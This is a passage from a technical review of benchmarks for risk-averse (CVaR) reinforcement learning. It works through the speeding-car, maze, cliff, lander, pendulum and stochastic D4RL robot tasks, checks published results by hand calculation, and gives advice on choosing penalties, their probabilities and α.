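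The same check on RAAC's return of 48 gives an average of 32.2 steps, again about one fewer than the table's 33. A car that levels off at a speed between 0.92 and 0.95 takes 32 steps. The penalty applies only above 1, so a car that accelerates to exactly 1 and holds that speed avoids it and arrives in 30 steps with a return of 70. RAAC therefore correctly learned to stay within the speed limit, but the paper's claim that it learned the policy with the highest CVaR is wrong. Some margin below the limit is understandable in a learned policy, because a slight overshoot exposes the car to penalties.

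D4PG also missed its optimum. If the car reaches speed 1, cruises for one step, and then accelerates again, it still arrives on step 23, with 11 draws instead of 12, and its mean return is 85.

### Which odds separate the agents

Full throttle has a mean return of 140 − 300p, where p is the penalty probability. The next table compares it with two slower drives: RAAC's, which returns 48, and the 30-step drive at the speed limit, which returns 70. In each comparison, the agents can choose only full throttle or the slower drive.

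| p | Mean, full throttle | 0.1-CVaR, full throttle | Who speeds if the alternative is 48 | Who speeds if the alternative is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 125 | 84.5 | both | both |
| 0.1 | 110 | 57.4 | both | risk-neutral only |
| 0.15 | 95 | 34.6 | risk-neutral only | risk-neutral only |
| 0.2 | 80 | 15.9 | risk-neutral only | risk-neutral only |
| 0.25 | 65 | −3.0 | risk-neutral only | neither |
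| 0.3 | 50 | −22.5 | risk-neutral only | neither |
| 0.4 | 20 | −53.9 | neither | neither |

When full throttle is compared with RAAC's drive, the two objectives lead to different behavior for p between about 0.126 and 0.307. Below that range both agents speed, and above it neither does. When full throttle is compared with driving at the limit, the range is about 0.08 to 0.23. The published value of 0.2 lies inside both ranges, but it is near the top of the second, which is the one that matters for an agent able to drive at the limit. At 0.2, full throttle beats driving at the limit by only 10 on average, equal to the reward lost in one step.

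These bounds leave out policies that speed for only part of the way, and including them changes the answer somewhat. The drive with 11 draws has a mean of 140 − 275p, so a risk-neutral agent has a reason to speed until p reaches about 0.25. At p = 0.2, no drive that accelerates to the limit, cruises and then accelerates again has a higher 0.1-CVaR than staying at the limit. The published setting therefore still separates the objectives with these drives included, but a designer who changes p would have to repeat the search.

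The risk level matters much less here than the odds. At p = 0.2, an agent that maximises α-CVaR prefers RAAC's drive to full throttle for any α below about 0.44, and prefers the drive at the limit to full throttle for any α below about 0.82. A slow drive therefore shows that an agent is risk-averse to some degree, but not whether it was trained for the worst tenth of outcomes or the worst third. As with the RAMAC bandit, it also doesn't show whether the agent dislikes losses or variance.

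### Why WCPG sped

Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute WCPG's failure to its Gaussian assumption. They argue that this assumption makes WCPG underestimate the variance of full throttle and so overestimate its CVaR, which leads it to choose full throttle over the slower drive. They add that a binomial count approaches a Gaussian only over many draws, and that the task's risky steps, at most thirteen, are too few. Singh, Zhang and Chen had already expressed a reservation about the same assumption in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

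The size of the error is easy to work out. One penalty draw has a variance of 25² · 0.2 · 0.8 = 100. Twelve draws have a variance of 1,200, which is a standard deviation of 34.6. A Gaussian with a mean of 80 and this standard deviation has a 0.1-CVaR of

80 − 1.755 · 34.6 ≈ 19.2

The Gaussian estimate for speeding is 19.2, about 3 above the true value of 15.9 but still far below the slower drive's 48. An agent with the correct mean and variance would therefore choose the slower drive, even if it wrongly believed that returns were Gaussian.

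The underestimated variance must therefore account for nearly all of full throttle's apparent advantage, and the underestimate has to be large. Full throttle looks better than a guaranteed 48 only if the predicted standard deviation is below 18.2, which means the predicted variance is at most 28% of the true variance. It looks better than a guaranteed 70 only if the predicted variance is below 3% of the true variance.

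A Gaussian assumption does not by itself produce such an error, because WCPG trains its critic with one recursion for the mean and another for the variance, and both hold for returns of any shape. The difficulty may be numerical, though this is only a guess. The variance is a small difference between large squared values, particularly close to the goal. If 350 of the return remains, an error of 1 in the predicted mean changes its square by about 700, seven times the variance that one penalty draw contributes.

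An error in the CVaR formula is another possible explanation. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* gives the weight on the standard deviation as φ(α)/Φ(α), where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution. At α = 0.1 this is 0.735. The correct weight is φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α, which is the 1.755 used above. If the code followed the printed formula, full throttle would score 80 − 0.735 · 34.6, or about 54.5, even with a perfect estimate of the variance. That is higher than 48 but lower than 70. The formula could be just a misprint, and checking whether it affected the result would require the code that trained WCPG on the car.

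A mismatch between risk in each state and risk over the whole episode is an unlikely cause, because RAAC also applies its risk measure state by state and still learned to drive slowly.

The published results include the drive that WCPG chose but not its critic's predictions, which would show which explanation is right. At the start of a full-throttle drive, the critic should predict a mean of about 80 and a standard deviation of about 34.6 (without discounting). A much smaller standard deviation would suggest that the variance estimate is at fault, while a correct one would suggest a problem with the formula or the actor's training. Until someone reports these predictions, WCPG's row is good evidence that this implementation failed on this task, but only weak evidence that Gaussian critics fail on risky tasks.

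### Choosing the penalty, its probability and α

The same arithmetic works for any task in which a risky policy competes with a safe one. Let G be the risky policy's return when no penalty occurs, S the safe policy's certain return, and D = G − S the benefit of taking the risk. The risky policy makes n independent draws, each with probability p of a penalty c. Let M be the average number of penalties in the worst fraction α of its episodes. Then:

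- a risk-neutral agent takes the risk if c · n · p < D
- an agent that maximises α-CVaR declines it if c · M > D

The penalty must therefore lie between D/M and D/(np). For the car, if the safe policy is to drive at the speed limit, D = 140 − 70 = 70, np = 2.4 and M = 4.97, so c has to be between about 14 and 29. The published value of 25 is in this range but nearer the top. A penalty of 20 would be better balanced. Full throttle would then have a mean of 92 and a CVaR of about 41, compared with 70 for driving at the limit, so each kind of agent would lose more than 20 by choosing the wrong policy.

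Rarer penalties widen the range. The ratio of its upper end to its lower end is M/(np), which is about 2 for the car and can never exceed 1/α. With p = 0.01 and everything else unchanged, any penalty between about 66 and 583 separates the two agents. If the environment draws only once per drive, with probability 0.05, the range is 140 to 1,400. A designer who is unsure how well the agents will drive should prefer these wider ranges, provided the agents get enough experience to encounter the penalty.

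The choice of α should depend on the chance of a loss per episode, not per step. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) uses a driving game that draws the behaviour of the car ahead 20 times per episode, with a 0.002 probability of hard braking each time, so about 3.9% of episodes include an emergency brake. Agents are scored on the worst 1% of episodes, all of which can include one. If the benchmark used the worst 10% instead, more than 60% of those episodes would have no emergency brake, and ordinary differences in driving would influence the score much more.

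Comparing two policies is not enough for a final check, because an agent may find a third that the designer never considered. *Return Capping* (2025) describes such a case in the guarded maze, where a short path leads past a guard who may impose a random penalty. The original version penalizes the agent for time only during the first 32 steps. As a result, an agent that wanders without reaching the goal or meeting the guard has a better CVaR than one that takes the short path. The paper removes the 32-step limit. For any new task, a useful check is to compute the mean and CVaR of standing still, wandering, and entering the risky region only briefly.

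The last check concerns what the agents can learn. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) includes a driving task in which a short route across three hazardous cells gives the higher average return but ends in a crash in about 27% of drives, or roughly 10% per cell if the cells are equally dangerous. An agent that maximises CVaR takes the longer route when it knows the crash probability. An agent with the same objective that relied on its best single estimate of the probability behaved unsafely until it had seen enough of the hazard.

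A designer can catch both kinds of problem by training a risk-neutral agent first and recording how often it incurs the penalty. If it avoids the risky region, the benefit D is too small or the agent has not learned to collect it. If it enters the region but rarely incurs the penalty, the risk-averse agents will need more experience before their choices reflect their objective.

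## Small environments in which the best cautious policy is known

On the speeding car, RAAC had the highest CVaR of the three agents, but hand calculation showed that another policy has a much higher CVaR. Comparing the agents only with each other would not have revealed that gap. A known optimum also helps to diagnose failures. An agent that scores badly on every measure has not learned the task, while one that matches the best risk-neutral policy has learned it but ignored the risk.

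In an environment with a few hundred states, a computer can find the policy with the best CVaR to any desired accuracy. In somewhat larger tasks, the designer may still know which side or route a cautious agent should choose, even if nobody has computed the best score.

### Computing the best static CVaR

The calculation starts from another way of writing CVaR, as a maximum over a threshold y:

α-CVaR(G) = max over y of { y − (1/α) · E[max(y − G, 0)] }

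The term max(y − G, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which an episode's return falls below y. The maximum over y occurs when y is the VaR. Policy B from the opening example has a VaR of 15 at α = 0.25. Its return of −35 falls short by 50 and its return of 14 falls short by 1, so the average shortfall over ten episodes is 5.1. This gives 15 − 5.1/0.25 = −5.4, as before.

With y fixed, the agent only has to minimise an average, which standard methods can do. The full procedure, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, is as follows (without discounting):

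1. Fix a threshold y.
2. Extend each state with the running total k of the rewards received so far. Charge the agent nothing until the episode ends, and then charge it the shortfall max(y − k, 0).
3. Work backwards from the last step, choosing in each extended state the action with the lowest average shortfall.
4. Repeat for other values of y, and keep the one that gives the highest value of y minus the average shortfall divided by α.

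If only finitely many returns are possible, trying those values as thresholds is enough, because every policy's VaR is one of them.

### Why the best action can depend on past rewards

Suppose an episode has two steps. The first gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second, the agent chooses between a certain 2 and a gamble that gives 12 or −4 with equal probability, for an average of 4. The objective is 0.5-CVaR. The possible returns are −4, 2, 6, 12 and 22, so these are the thresholds to try:

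| y | Best action after 0 | Best action after 10 | Average shortfall | y − shortfall/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | either | either | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | certain 2 | either | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | certain 2 | either | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | gamble | certain 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 22 | gamble | gamble | 13 | −4 |

The best policy gambles after a first reward of 0 and takes the certain 2 after a first reward of 10. Its 0.5-CVaR is 4. With the threshold at y = 12, an agent that received 0 cannot exceed it, so only the average matters, and the gamble has the higher average. An agent that received 10 needs 2 more to reach the threshold, and gambling could leave it short.

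A memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state, cannot make this distinction if the state leaves out the first reward. Its 0.5-CVaR is 2 if it always takes the certain 2 and 1 if it always gambles, and randomizing between them doesn't raise it above 2. A method restricted to memoryless policies would therefore fall short of the optimum here even with perfect training.

The example also shows why the search over y has to cover the whole range. The value stays at 2 between y = 2 and y = 8 and rises to its maximum of 4 only beyond y = 8. A search that started at y = 5 and looked for nearby improvements would stop there.

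### A recent version of the calculation

The 2011 procedure gives the agent no feedback until the episode ends, which makes it hard to use for learning from experience. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread the same information over the steps. If y is the threshold that remains and r is the next reward, the agent receives

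max(y, 0) − max(y − r, 0)

and the remaining threshold becomes (y − r)/γ. In the example with y = 12, a first reward of 10 counts in full and leaves a threshold of 2. After that, a reward of 12 counts as only 2, because anything above the threshold doesn't improve the CVaR, while a reward of −4 counts in full.

Without discounting, this is the same per-step reward as in return capping, which fixes y at an estimate of the best policy's VaR and, in the experiments below, trains a memoryless policy. Muni and colleagues instead include the remaining threshold in the state and solve for all its values together, so a single run gives the best policy at every α.

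The remaining threshold can take any value in a range, so the computer must round it to a grid. Muni and colleagues prove that, when no reward is positive, rounding in one direction gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding in the other gives an upper bound. A benchmark designer can compute both and publish the interval. The general error formula is much less useful because, with rewards between −10 and 0, a discount factor of 0.95, α = 0.1 and 5,000 grid values, it guarantees only that each bound is within about 15 of the best CVaR. In the experiments, the two bounds converged as the grid became finer.

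The test environment is a grid with craters. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and each crater a penalty of 10. The robot sometimes slips in an unintended direction, so the risk comes from movement rather than from a random reward. With 10 training runs and 10,000 test episodes per policy, the agents entered fewer craters as α fell. The preferred route changed from a short corridor to a longer, safer path at α between about 0.5 and 0.6. In the same range, the version that learned from experience differed slightly from the computed solution, as one might expect when two routes are almost equally good.

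### Mazes with one noisy cell

Luo and Delage adapt Greenberg and colleagues' guarded maze for their experiments. The agent moves up, down, left or right, loses 1 per step and receives 10 at the goal. The shortest path crosses a red cell, where the reward is −1 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30. A longer path avoids the red cell. Episodes last at most 100 steps, and α is 0.1.

The noise in the red cell averages zero, so a risk-neutral agent takes the short path. Crossing the cell once lowers the 0.1-CVaR by 1.755 standard deviations, or about 52.7. With a penalty of 1 per step, a detour around the cell gives a higher 0.1-CVaR if it adds at most 52 steps. The limit is about 62 steps at α = 0.05, 38 at α = 0.25 and 24 at α = 0.5.

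Taking a short detour therefore shows only that an agent is somewhat risk-averse. If the safe path is 4 steps longer, even an agent with α = 0.9 takes it. To check the risk level itself, a designer could make the safe path 46 steps longer, which is worthwhile only for α below about 0.16.

The step limit also matters. In this maze, wandering for 100 steps gives a return of −100, while a ten-step path through the red cell has a 0.1-CVaR of about −53, so reaching the goal by either route is better than wandering. This was not true in the original guarded maze, where the time penalty stopped after 32 steps.

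The best policy in this maze doesn't need memory. Before the red cell, rewards depend only on the agent's route. After it, walking straight to the goal is optimal whatever the draw was. The maze is therefore a fair test for memoryless methods, but it can't measure what they lose without memory. A test of memory would need a choice after the draw, like the one in the two-step example.

Trinh and colleagues use another variant, in which the guard's reward is −60, −30, 0, 30 or 60, episodes last at most 20 steps and α is 0.25. They describe the draw as normal but don't list the probabilities. Their results suggest a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 30, rounded to the nearest of the five values. This would give −30 or −60 in 30.9% of draws, or 61.7 in 200, and planners that store only averages had a severe guard outcome in 60 to 62 of 200 test episodes.

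On that reading, passing the guard lowers the 0.25-CVaR by 38, more than the total penalty for standing still for the whole episode. A planner could therefore avoid every severe outcome without reaching the goal, so the number of severe outcomes is not enough on its own to show good planning. The published CVaR scores don't settle the matter, because they lie between −0.14 and −0.04, which doesn't fit a penalty of 1 per step.

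### Cliffs, traps and puddles

Cliff walking is an old exercise in reinforcement learning, in which the shortest path to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. In Trinh and colleagues' version, the reward is −1 for an ordinary step, 5 for reaching the goal and −20 for falling off the cliff. Movement is certain except in windy cells, where the agent has a 2% chance of being dragged over the edge. Episodes last at most 32 steps, and α is 0.05.

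The planners that store only averages fell in about 8 of 200 test episodes, the rate that a route through two windy cells would produce. A fall lowers the return by roughly 25, including the lost goal reward. The shortcut's risk therefore lowers the average return by about 1 and the 0.05-CVaR by about 20. The task thus separates risk-neutral from risk-averse agents if the safe route is between 2 and 18 steps longer.

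The same calculation applies to the three grid problems in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by Théate and Ernst. In one of them, the trap's penalty equals that of 2.25 ordinary steps on average and 9 steps in 0.1-CVaR. Two routes between the same cells on a four-direction grid always differ by an even number of steps, so the agents choose differently only if the detour around such a trap is 4, 6 or 8 steps longer. The problem with two equally distant goals needs no route calculation because the goals differ only in their rewards.

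In the puddle world of Panda and colleagues, any policy that avoids the noisy block removes all the reward noise, so the cautious behavior is known. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, their random-scaling method cut the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500, while the average return stayed between roughly 35 and 40. These results are averages over 10 training runs.

Even after the 83% reduction, a variance of 500 means a standard deviation of about 22. If movement is deterministic, the returns of a policy that always goes round the block should have almost no variance, apart from differences in the length of the route. The remaining variance probably comes from random exploratory actions, since the figures describe returns during training.

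The puddle world is also easy for a variance-averse agent. Arriving ten steps later lowers the value of the goal by about 4, so an agent that subtracts the true variance times a coefficient prefers a ten-step detour once that coefficient exceeds about 0.0013. The published coefficients are not directly comparable with this figure because they multiply other estimates of variability. In the continuous version, the puddle is a circle of radius 0.2 in the centre of a unit square. The two new methods reduced variance by 40–50% there, and Panda and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to errors in the approximate value estimates.

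### A treasure, a road network and a betting game

Trinh and colleagues compare their planners CATSO and PATSO, which store a distribution of returns for each action, with planners that store only averages. CATSO records returns on a grid of values, and PATSO keeps a list of weighted samples. The 0.05- or 0.25-CVaR scores below are averages over 50 runs with 200 test episodes each. The last column was calculated by hand from the published rewards.

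| Task | α | Best average-only planner | CATSO | PATSO | Available to a cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | 0.25 | −10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cliff shortcut | 0.05 | −13.3 | 0 | 0 | 0, with five ordinary steps |
| Road network | 0.05 | −31.6 | −31.4 | −28.2 | −28, if lanes lead to the goal |
| Betting game | 0.25 | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 | at least 0 |

The treasure task offers a choice between a certain reward of 2 and a risky branch that yields 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. The agent can also abandon the risky branch for −1 after receiving an unreliable hint. The gamble averages 194, so a risk-neutral planner takes it, while CATSO and PATSO took the certain 2. The loss is so common that any agent with α below about 0.61 would prefer the certain 2 to ignoring the hint and gambling. The task is therefore a good check that a method works at all, but it reveals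 little about how the method responds to rare losses.

In the road network, the agent makes up to seven moves, and each type of road has a low, medium and high cost with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4:

| Road | Low | Medium | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Street | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Main road | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Highway | 1 | 2 | 10 | 4.8 |

On these figures, highways incur the high penalty 40% of the time and are worse than lanes even on average, although Trinh and colleagues describe them as usually having a low penalty and rarely an extreme one. Neither a risk-neutral nor a risk-averse agent should use a highway unless the map makes it a shortcut. The useful test of risk aversion is the choice between streets, which have the lowest average penalty, and lanes, which have no risk.

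Seven moves along lanes always total −28, and seven along streets have a 0.05-CVaR of about −31.1. PATSO's result of −28.2 is close to the lane figure, while the other planners' results are close to the street figure. CATSO had the smallest error in its estimate of the best value (1.4, compared with 5.1 for PATSO), but its route was hardly better than those of the average-only planners. Ranking the two by value estimates alone would put CATSO ahead of PATSO, even though PATSO's route was better.

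The betting game comes from Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 paper. In each of six rounds, the agent bets some number of eighths of its money, from none to all of it. The game ends early if the agent goes bankrupt or its money reaches a maximum. The agent observes its current money, so the state already contains the running total that the exact calculation needs.

CATSO and PATSO both scored below the simplest cautious policy, which is to bet nothing in every round for a certain return of 0. However, they went bankrupt less often than the average-only planners (about 2 and 8 times in 200 episodes, against 21 to 23). Their low scores may be due to the test using the planner for the first bet and another rule for later ones. The mismatch between dynamic CVaR in planning and static CVaR in scoring doesn't explain the scores, because both measures give a certain return of 0 the value 0. CATSO's standard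 deviation of 5.6 across runs suggests that some runs came much closer to a cautious policy than others.

Trinh and colleagues list α among the settings they tuned for CATSO and PATSO. But α defines what counts as a good policy, so a benchmark should fix it before any tuning.

### A lander and a pendulum

Luo and Delage also modify two standard control tasks so that cautious behaviour is easy to recognise. The designer knows which region a risk-averse agent should avoid in each task, although the best CVaR is not available for either.

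In LunarLander, the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft safely, and a successful landing earns 100. In the modified version, landing to the right of the middle of the pad also adds zero-mean Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the reward, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer either side. Episodes last at most 500 steps, and α is 0.2.

At α = 0.2, Gaussian noise lowers the CVaR by 1.4 standard deviations. If the rest of the return is fixed, always landing on the right lowers the CVaR by 140, landing equally often on each side lowers it by about 97, and landing on the right one time in ten lowers it by about 20, so an agent that lands on the left 90% of the time is still noticeably short of the best result. The reduction of 140 is also larger than the landing reward of 100, so an agent that could not steer left would have a higher CVaR if it did not land. A benchmark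 should therefore report how often the agent lands as well as which side it lands on.

In InvertedPendulum, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step for up to 300 steps. The modified reward adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, drawn afresh at each step, whenever the cart's position exceeds 0.01. An agent that balances the pole for the full episode gets a return of 300 if it stays outside the noisy region. If it stays inside, its average return is still 300, but its 0.2-CVaR is 300 − 1.4 · 10 · √300, or about 58.

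The noise can make early failure look safer, as with the robot that did best by falling over at once. A cart that stays in the noisy region and drops the pole after one step has a 0.2-CVaR of −13. Balancing there for longer gives a higher CVaR only after 169 steps.

Luo and Delage compared five risk-averse methods on the maze, the lander and the pendulum. CVaR policy gradient updates the policy from only the worst episodes in each batch of 20, using two in the maze and four in the other tasks. Predictive CVaR policy gradient weights rewards by the predicted chance that an episode will end in the worst fraction. The mixture method combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. Their own method, CVaR-VaR, adds an objective based on the quantiles in the tail, so it can learn from every episode. The table summarises the learning curves, which average 10 training runs.

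| Method | Maze: long path | Lander: left side | Pendulum: quiet region |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | no, failed to learn | no | yes, but learned slowly |
| Predictive CVaR policy gradient | no, return collapsed | no, failed to learn | not consistently |
| Return capping | in some runs | no, despite high returns | not consistently |
| Mixture method | not tested | no, little better than CVaR policy gradient | slower than most others |
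| CVaR-VaR | yes | yes, rate close to 1 | yes |

Return capping needs the VaR of the best policy as an input. The best policy in the maze is known, so Luo and Delage could supply the exact value. Even with this unusual advantage, return capping did not find the long path in every run. Luo and Delage left the mixture method out of the maze tests because its risk-neutral part was already fixed at the optimal risk-neutral policy, which would have given the method part of the solution.

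CVaR-VaR was the only method that reached the cautious behaviour in all three tasks. This is good evidence that it works under these settings, although its designers ran the comparison and used only 20 episodes per update, a small batch for methods that discard most of their data. Results on one small task are also a weak guide to results on another. CVaR policy gradient was strongly risk-averse on the pendulum but failed completely in the maze, where its learning signal vanishes if the worst episodes all have the same return.

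### What small tasks leave out

Exact solutions depend on small state spaces. A 12 × 12 grid with 5,000 values for the remaining threshold has 720,000 extended states, which an ordinary computer handles easily. A robot whose state consists of 17 numbers, each divided into only ten levels, has 10¹⁷ states before the threshold is added. Muni and colleagues tested their algorithms only on tables and left neural networks to future work. The lander and the pendulum require approximation, but their states contain only eight and four numbers respectively, so success on them is weak evidence that a method can control a body with many joints while learning which movements are dangerous.

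The hazards are unrealistic as well. In the mazes, the lander and the pendulum, the noise is symmetric, so these tests cannot distinguish an agent that avoids losses from one that avoids variance. The hazard stays in the same place, and noise is sampled every time an agent crosses it, whereas a real machine may run safely for thousands of hours before something breaks. Real damage also tends to last, as when a broken joint limits what a robot can do, but an agent that loses 60 to the guard can continue to the goal unimpeded.

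## Walking and running robots with random penalties

Along with the speeding car, Armengol Urpí and colleagues introduced random penalties for three simulated robots. They changed the rewards in D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot data for offline learning. Later papers call the result stochastic D4RL. The robots all move in a vertical plane: HalfCheetah runs on two legs, Walker2D walks upright on two, and Hopper hops on one.

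With r(s, a) for the ordinary reward, the rewards are

- HalfCheetah: R = r(s, a) − 70 · [v > v*] · B
- Walker2D: R = r(s, a) − 30 · [|θ| > 0.5] · B
- Hopper: R = r(s, a) − 50 · [|θ| > 0.1] · B

The brackets and the random draw B work as in the car task, except that B equals 1 with probability 0.1. The forward speed is v, and HalfCheetah's speed limit v* is 4 for data from a half-trained "medium" agent and 10 for data from an expert. The tilt of the body is θ, in radians, and the permitted tilt is equivalent to about 29 degrees for Walker2D and 6 degrees for Hopper. Both of these robots fall at twice their permitted tilt, which ends the episode. Episodes last 200 steps for HalfCheetah and up to 500 for the others.

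In Armengol Urpí and colleagues' penalty formula for HalfCheetah, a robot that stays above the limit for a whole episode incurs 20 penalties on average and keeps running after each one. The penalty is therefore neither rare nor catastrophic, although they describe it as both and say it represents the robot breaking.

### One name, several tasks

Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, reused the three formulas within months and added data from an agent's whole training history. The 2024 paper on diffusion policies for risk-averse behaviour also adopted the design. Moghimi and Ku used it in 2025 for both offline and online learning. In 2026, Fukazawa and colleagues changed HalfCheetah's penalty probability and one of its speed limits.

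| | Armengol Urpí and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Moghimi and Ku | Fukazawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah penalty | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Its probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah speed limit | 4 (medium), 10 (expert) | 4 (medium, mixed), 10 (expert) | 4 | 5 (medium-replay), 10 (medium-expert) |
| Data | medium, expert | medium, mixed, expert | medium, or online learning | medium-replay, medium-expert |
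| CVaR level in the results | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Scores | raw returns | raw returns | 0 = random policy, 100 = expert | raw returns |

"Mixed" and "medium-replay" both mean the experience that the medium agent collected while it was learning. "Medium-expert" combines medium and expert data.

The number of test episodes also differs. Armengol Urpí and colleagues test each trained policy on 100 episodes, so the 0.1-CVaR is the average of the worst ten returns. Ma and colleagues use ten episodes, so it is the single worst return. Fukazawa and colleagues pool ten episodes from each of five training runs, so it is the average of the worst five of 50 returns. Those five may all come from one run that went badly, in which case they reflect the reliability of training more than the risk a given policy takes.

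Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the penalty formula is identical. Hopper's penalty, probability and tilt limit are the same in all four papers. Yet on Hopper's replay data, CODAC, the method of Ma and colleagues, had an average return of 1,551 and a CVaR of 1,450 in their own tests, but −48 and −160 in the tests by Fukazawa and colleagues. ORAAC, the offline method of Armengol Urpí and colleagues, fell from 876 and 525 to −18 and −129. Possible causes include different releases of the D4RL data and different settings for the methods. These shifts of about 650 to 1,600 are as large as many of the differences between methods within a single paper, so anyone who wants to compare a new method with these has to rerun them.

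### Does speeding pay on average?

Stochastic D4RL can separate risk-neutral from risk-averse agents only if breaking the limit earns more in ordinary rewards than it loses in penalties on average. In the standard HalfCheetah task, the reward per step is the forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared motor commands. The six commands each lie between −1 and 1, so this deduction is at most 0.6. Apart from the deduction, each extra unit of speed adds one unit of reward.

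A step above the limit costs 7 on average if the penalty has probability 0.1, and 3.5 if it has probability 0.05. A robot that runs just below the limit earns about v* per step. Speeding is better on average only if the robot exceeds the limit by more than the average penalty:

| Version of HalfCheetah | Speed limit | Average penalty per step | Speeding pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.1, medium data | 4 | 7 | 11 |
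| Probability 0.1, expert data | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Probability 0.05, medium-replay data | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Probability 0.05, medium-expert data | 10 | 3.5 | 13.5 |

The recorded robots don't run that fast. With penalties included, the expert data average a reward of 727 per 200 steps, or 3.6 per step. If nearly every step is above the limit, adding back the average penalty of 7 gives an ordinary reward of 10.6 per step, which fits a speed slightly above 10. The medium agent trained only until it reached half the expert's return, so its speed is probably around 5. In all four versions, a good risk-neutral agent should therefore slow down, as a risk-averse one should.

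An agent that learns online can try speeds outside the recorded data. At a steady speed v above a limit of 4, the average return is 200v − 1,400, and the 0.1-CVaR is about 540 lower. Running just below the limit gives a return of 800. A risk-neutral agent therefore exceeds the limit if it can run faster than 11, and an agent that maximises 0.1-CVaR does so if it can run faster than about 13.7. The two agents choose differently only if the robot's top speed is in the narrow range between those values.

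The objectives can still lead to different margins below the speed limit. A running robot's speed varies within each stride, so an average just below the limit would incur many penalties. Suppose the speed varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 around an average that the agent chooses, and the limit is 4. If we ignore the start and the motor commands, the best average speed is about 3.1 for a risk-neutral agent and 2.9 for a 0.1-CVaR agent. The slower run's average return is about 10 lower (560 instead of 570), but its CVaR is about 35 higher. An experiment would need many runs to detect such a difference.

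In the standard Hopper and Walker2D tasks, the reward is the forward speed plus 1 for each step the robot stays up, minus a very small amount for motor commands. Each step beyond the tilt limit reduces the reward by an average of 5 in Hopper and 3 in Walker2D. The best published Hopper policy on the medium data in the 2021 paper earned about 3 per step and hardly ever incurred a penalty. Leaning further would improve its average return only if it added more than 5 in reward for each step beyond the limit. This seems unlikely, though it is possible because a brief lean might speed up a whole stride.

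A rarer and larger penalty would solve the problem for HalfCheetah. Suppose the limit is 5, the robot can run at 10.6, and the penalty has probability 0.001 per step. Speeding then earns 1,120 more per episode before penalties. A fast robot incurs 0.2 penalties per episode on average and 1.18 in its worst tenth of episodes, so with any penalty between about 950 and 5,600, speeding benefits a risk-neutral agent but hurts a 0.1-CVaR agent. With a penalty of 2,000, the first gains 720 by speeding and the second loses about 1,250. If a dataset had a million steps and half were above the limit, it would include about 500 penalties.

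### Results from 2026: RADAC

Fukazawa and colleagues tested RADAC, the diffusion version of RAMAC, against six other methods over five training runs. The strongest risk-neutral competitor was usually FQL, which also learns to generate actions like those in the data but optimizes them for average return.

| Robot and data | RADAC mean | RADAC CVaR | FQL mean | FQL CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 917 | 805 | 844 | 754 |
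| Walker2D, medium-expert | 1,709 | 573 | 1,309 | 468 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 1,278 | 801 | 341 | −9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 526 | 279 | 434 | 225 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 616 | 145 | 411 | 5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 386 | −8 | 373 | −62 |

RADAC had the highest CVaR of the seven methods in every task, and also the highest mean return. The higher mean is useful in practice, but it weakens the evidence that RADAC's high CVaR comes from risk aversion. The best risk-neutral policy has the highest possible mean return, so a risk-neutral agent with a lower mean than RADAC has not found that policy, and its poor CVaR may be due to the same failure.

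A more informative experiment removed parts of RADAC's objective. On Walker2D's replay data, pure imitation of the recorded actions had a mean return of 617 and a CVaR of −96, while full RADAC had 586 and 128. Adding the CVaR term lowered the mean by 31 and raised the CVaR by 224, the trade-off expected of a risk-averse method. On HalfCheetah's replay data, pure imitation reached 486 and 270, both higher than FQL's results, and full RADAC reached 519 and 341. Much of RADAC's lead over the other methods on HalfCheetah thus comes from its imitation component. These figures are averages over three runs, and the experiment did not include a version of RADAC that maximises the mean return.

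RADAC's lead also depended on episode length. When Fukazawa and colleagues extended all episodes to 1,000 steps, RADAC had the highest CVaR in only two of the six tasks. On Walker2D's medium-expert data, RADAC's CVaR was 323 (standard error 757), while FQL's was 448. The longer tests also appear to use results from a fixed point in training rather than the best one, so episode length may not be the only reason for the change.

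Two simple policies are useful baselines for these scores. On HalfCheetah, a robot that never moves receives about 0, and several of the published methods averaged less. On Hopper, standing upright earns about 1 per step, or 500 per episode. One of the 2021 agents apparently learned to do almost exactly that, with an average return of 475, a CVaR of 474 and a full 500 steps in every episode. None of the seven methods in the 2026 comparison reached 475 in either average return or CVaR on Hopper's replay data. An offline agent may not find a standing policy in data from a hopping robot, but without that policy's score in the results table, readers could mistake a CVaR of −8 for successful caution.

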